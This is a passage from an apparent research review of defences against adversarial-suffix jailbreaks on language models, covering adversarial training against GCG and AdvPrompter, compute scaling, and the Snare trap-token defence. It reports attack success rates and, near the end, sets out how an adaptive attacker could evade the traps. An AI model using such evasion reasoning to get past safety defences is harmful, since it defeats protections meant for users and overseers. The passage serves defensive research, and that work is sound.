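These results only show that the models resist an attacker who doesn't adapt. When Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter further against the fine-tuned models, its success rate recovered to roughly a third of its rate against the original models. That is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the one in the table. They tested only their own attack, so GCG or BEAST might do better. The only check for side effects they report is a general knowledge score, which wouldn't reveal whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

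Repeating the cycle of search and training should help further, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation this takes. The goal was to reduce the success rate of GCG with 128 iterations to 10% or less and keep it there at the next checkpoint, while keeping accuracy on normal inputs within two points of its starting value. The search used in training grew from 8 to 64 iterations over the rounds.

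The computation needed, including the searches, rose more slowly than model size. Leaving out one model size at a time gave estimates between 0.55 and 0.66 for the exponent. With an exponent of 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much computation (10^0.6 ≈ 4).

When the training strings came from a weaker attack, RandomToken, no model of any size reached the goal. A developer who relies on a poor search can therefore miss weaknesses during testing and then train on examples that don't fix them.

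### Snare: training a model to mislead the search

Du and colleagues try to control where a search ends up. They called their method TrapSuffix in the first version of the paper and later renamed it Snare. The developer chooses 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text, then makes pairs of random strings that are identical except that one of them contains a trap token. Fine-tuning on these pairs combines an ordinary language-modelling loss, which is meant to preserve the model's abilities, with four other terms:

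1. The string with the trap token should have a lower target-forcing loss than its partner, by at least 0.42.
2. Its loss should nevertheless stay high enough that the model doesn't give the target answer.
3. The gradient should favour trap tokens over all other replacements.
4. In response to a trap token, the model should prefer a harmless answer that doesn't look like a refusal to the target answer.

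For example, suppose the developer wants to stop searches from making the model say "The lake is calm", and `quartz` is a trap token. If `Mention the weather` has a loss of 4.4, the first term pushes the loss of `Mention the quartz` down to 3.98 or less, so a search will tend to keep the second string. The gradient shortlist also puts `quartz` near the top. But the model responds to this string with some other friendly sentence, which ends any search that stops at the first answer without a refusal phrase. If a search finds a string that works, the developer hopes it will contain a trap token and be easy to recognise.

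Du and colleagues tested the method with five attacks on three models, using 100 requests for each combination. The attacks' average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. Their abstract gives the final rate as below 0.01%, apparently because the table lists it as a fraction, 0.01.

The 1% figure leaves out successful attacks whose strings contained a trap token. Of the 1,500 attempts, 124 (about 8%) obtained the unwanted answer, and the developer could trace 109 of them. An attack called Transfer, which aims for strings that work on several models, succeeded in 91 of 300 attempts, and the developer could trace all 91 strings. The defence prevents most attacks, but much of its reported success depends on recognising strings that did work.

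Recognition can also produce false alarms. Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary instructions, so it would flag at most 20% of them, and possibly far fewer.

In the same comparison, attacks had an average success rate of 0.00 against GuardReasoner and WildGuard, two existing methods that check each request with a separate model. These two methods needed about 16 and 29 gigabytes of extra memory and added between two and ten seconds per request. TrapSuffix's main advantage is that it needs only 16 megabytes and adds almost no time. It had some effect on general ability, lowering Vicuna-13B's score on a knowledge test from 54.6% to 50.4%.

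In GCG and probe sampling runs, the loss fell further relative to its starting value on the defended models than on the undefended ones, even though the attacks succeeded less often on the defended models. Someone who looked only at the loss curves could wrongly conclude that the defence had made the models easier to attack.

Du and colleagues tested two ways an attacker might adapt, both with GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B. In one test, the attacker knew some or all of the trap tokens and avoided the ones it knew. No attack succeeded, even when the attacker knew them all. But this test used only 25 requests, and an attack with a true success rate of 5% would fail on all 25 about 28% of the time. In the other test, the attacker also had up to 4,000 iterations. The loss fell slightly, and again no attack succeeded.

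Both tests left the attacker's loss unchanged. An attacker who understood the design could use several different targets, the entropy loss, or a judge that ignores harmless answers. These changes would address the traps more directly than extra iterations.

None of the five attacks was a beam search, but the results for probe sampling, which uses GPT-2 to filter GCG's candidates, may indicate how one would fare. Only one of its five successful strings contained a trap token, and Du and colleagues suggest that the filter steered the search away from the traps. The beam searches BEAST and AdvPrompterOpt sample their proposals from a language model, which would rarely propose trap tokens because those were chosen for being rare in ordinary text. They might therefore avoid most of the traps even if the attacker didn't know about them, and any strings they found would be harder to trace.
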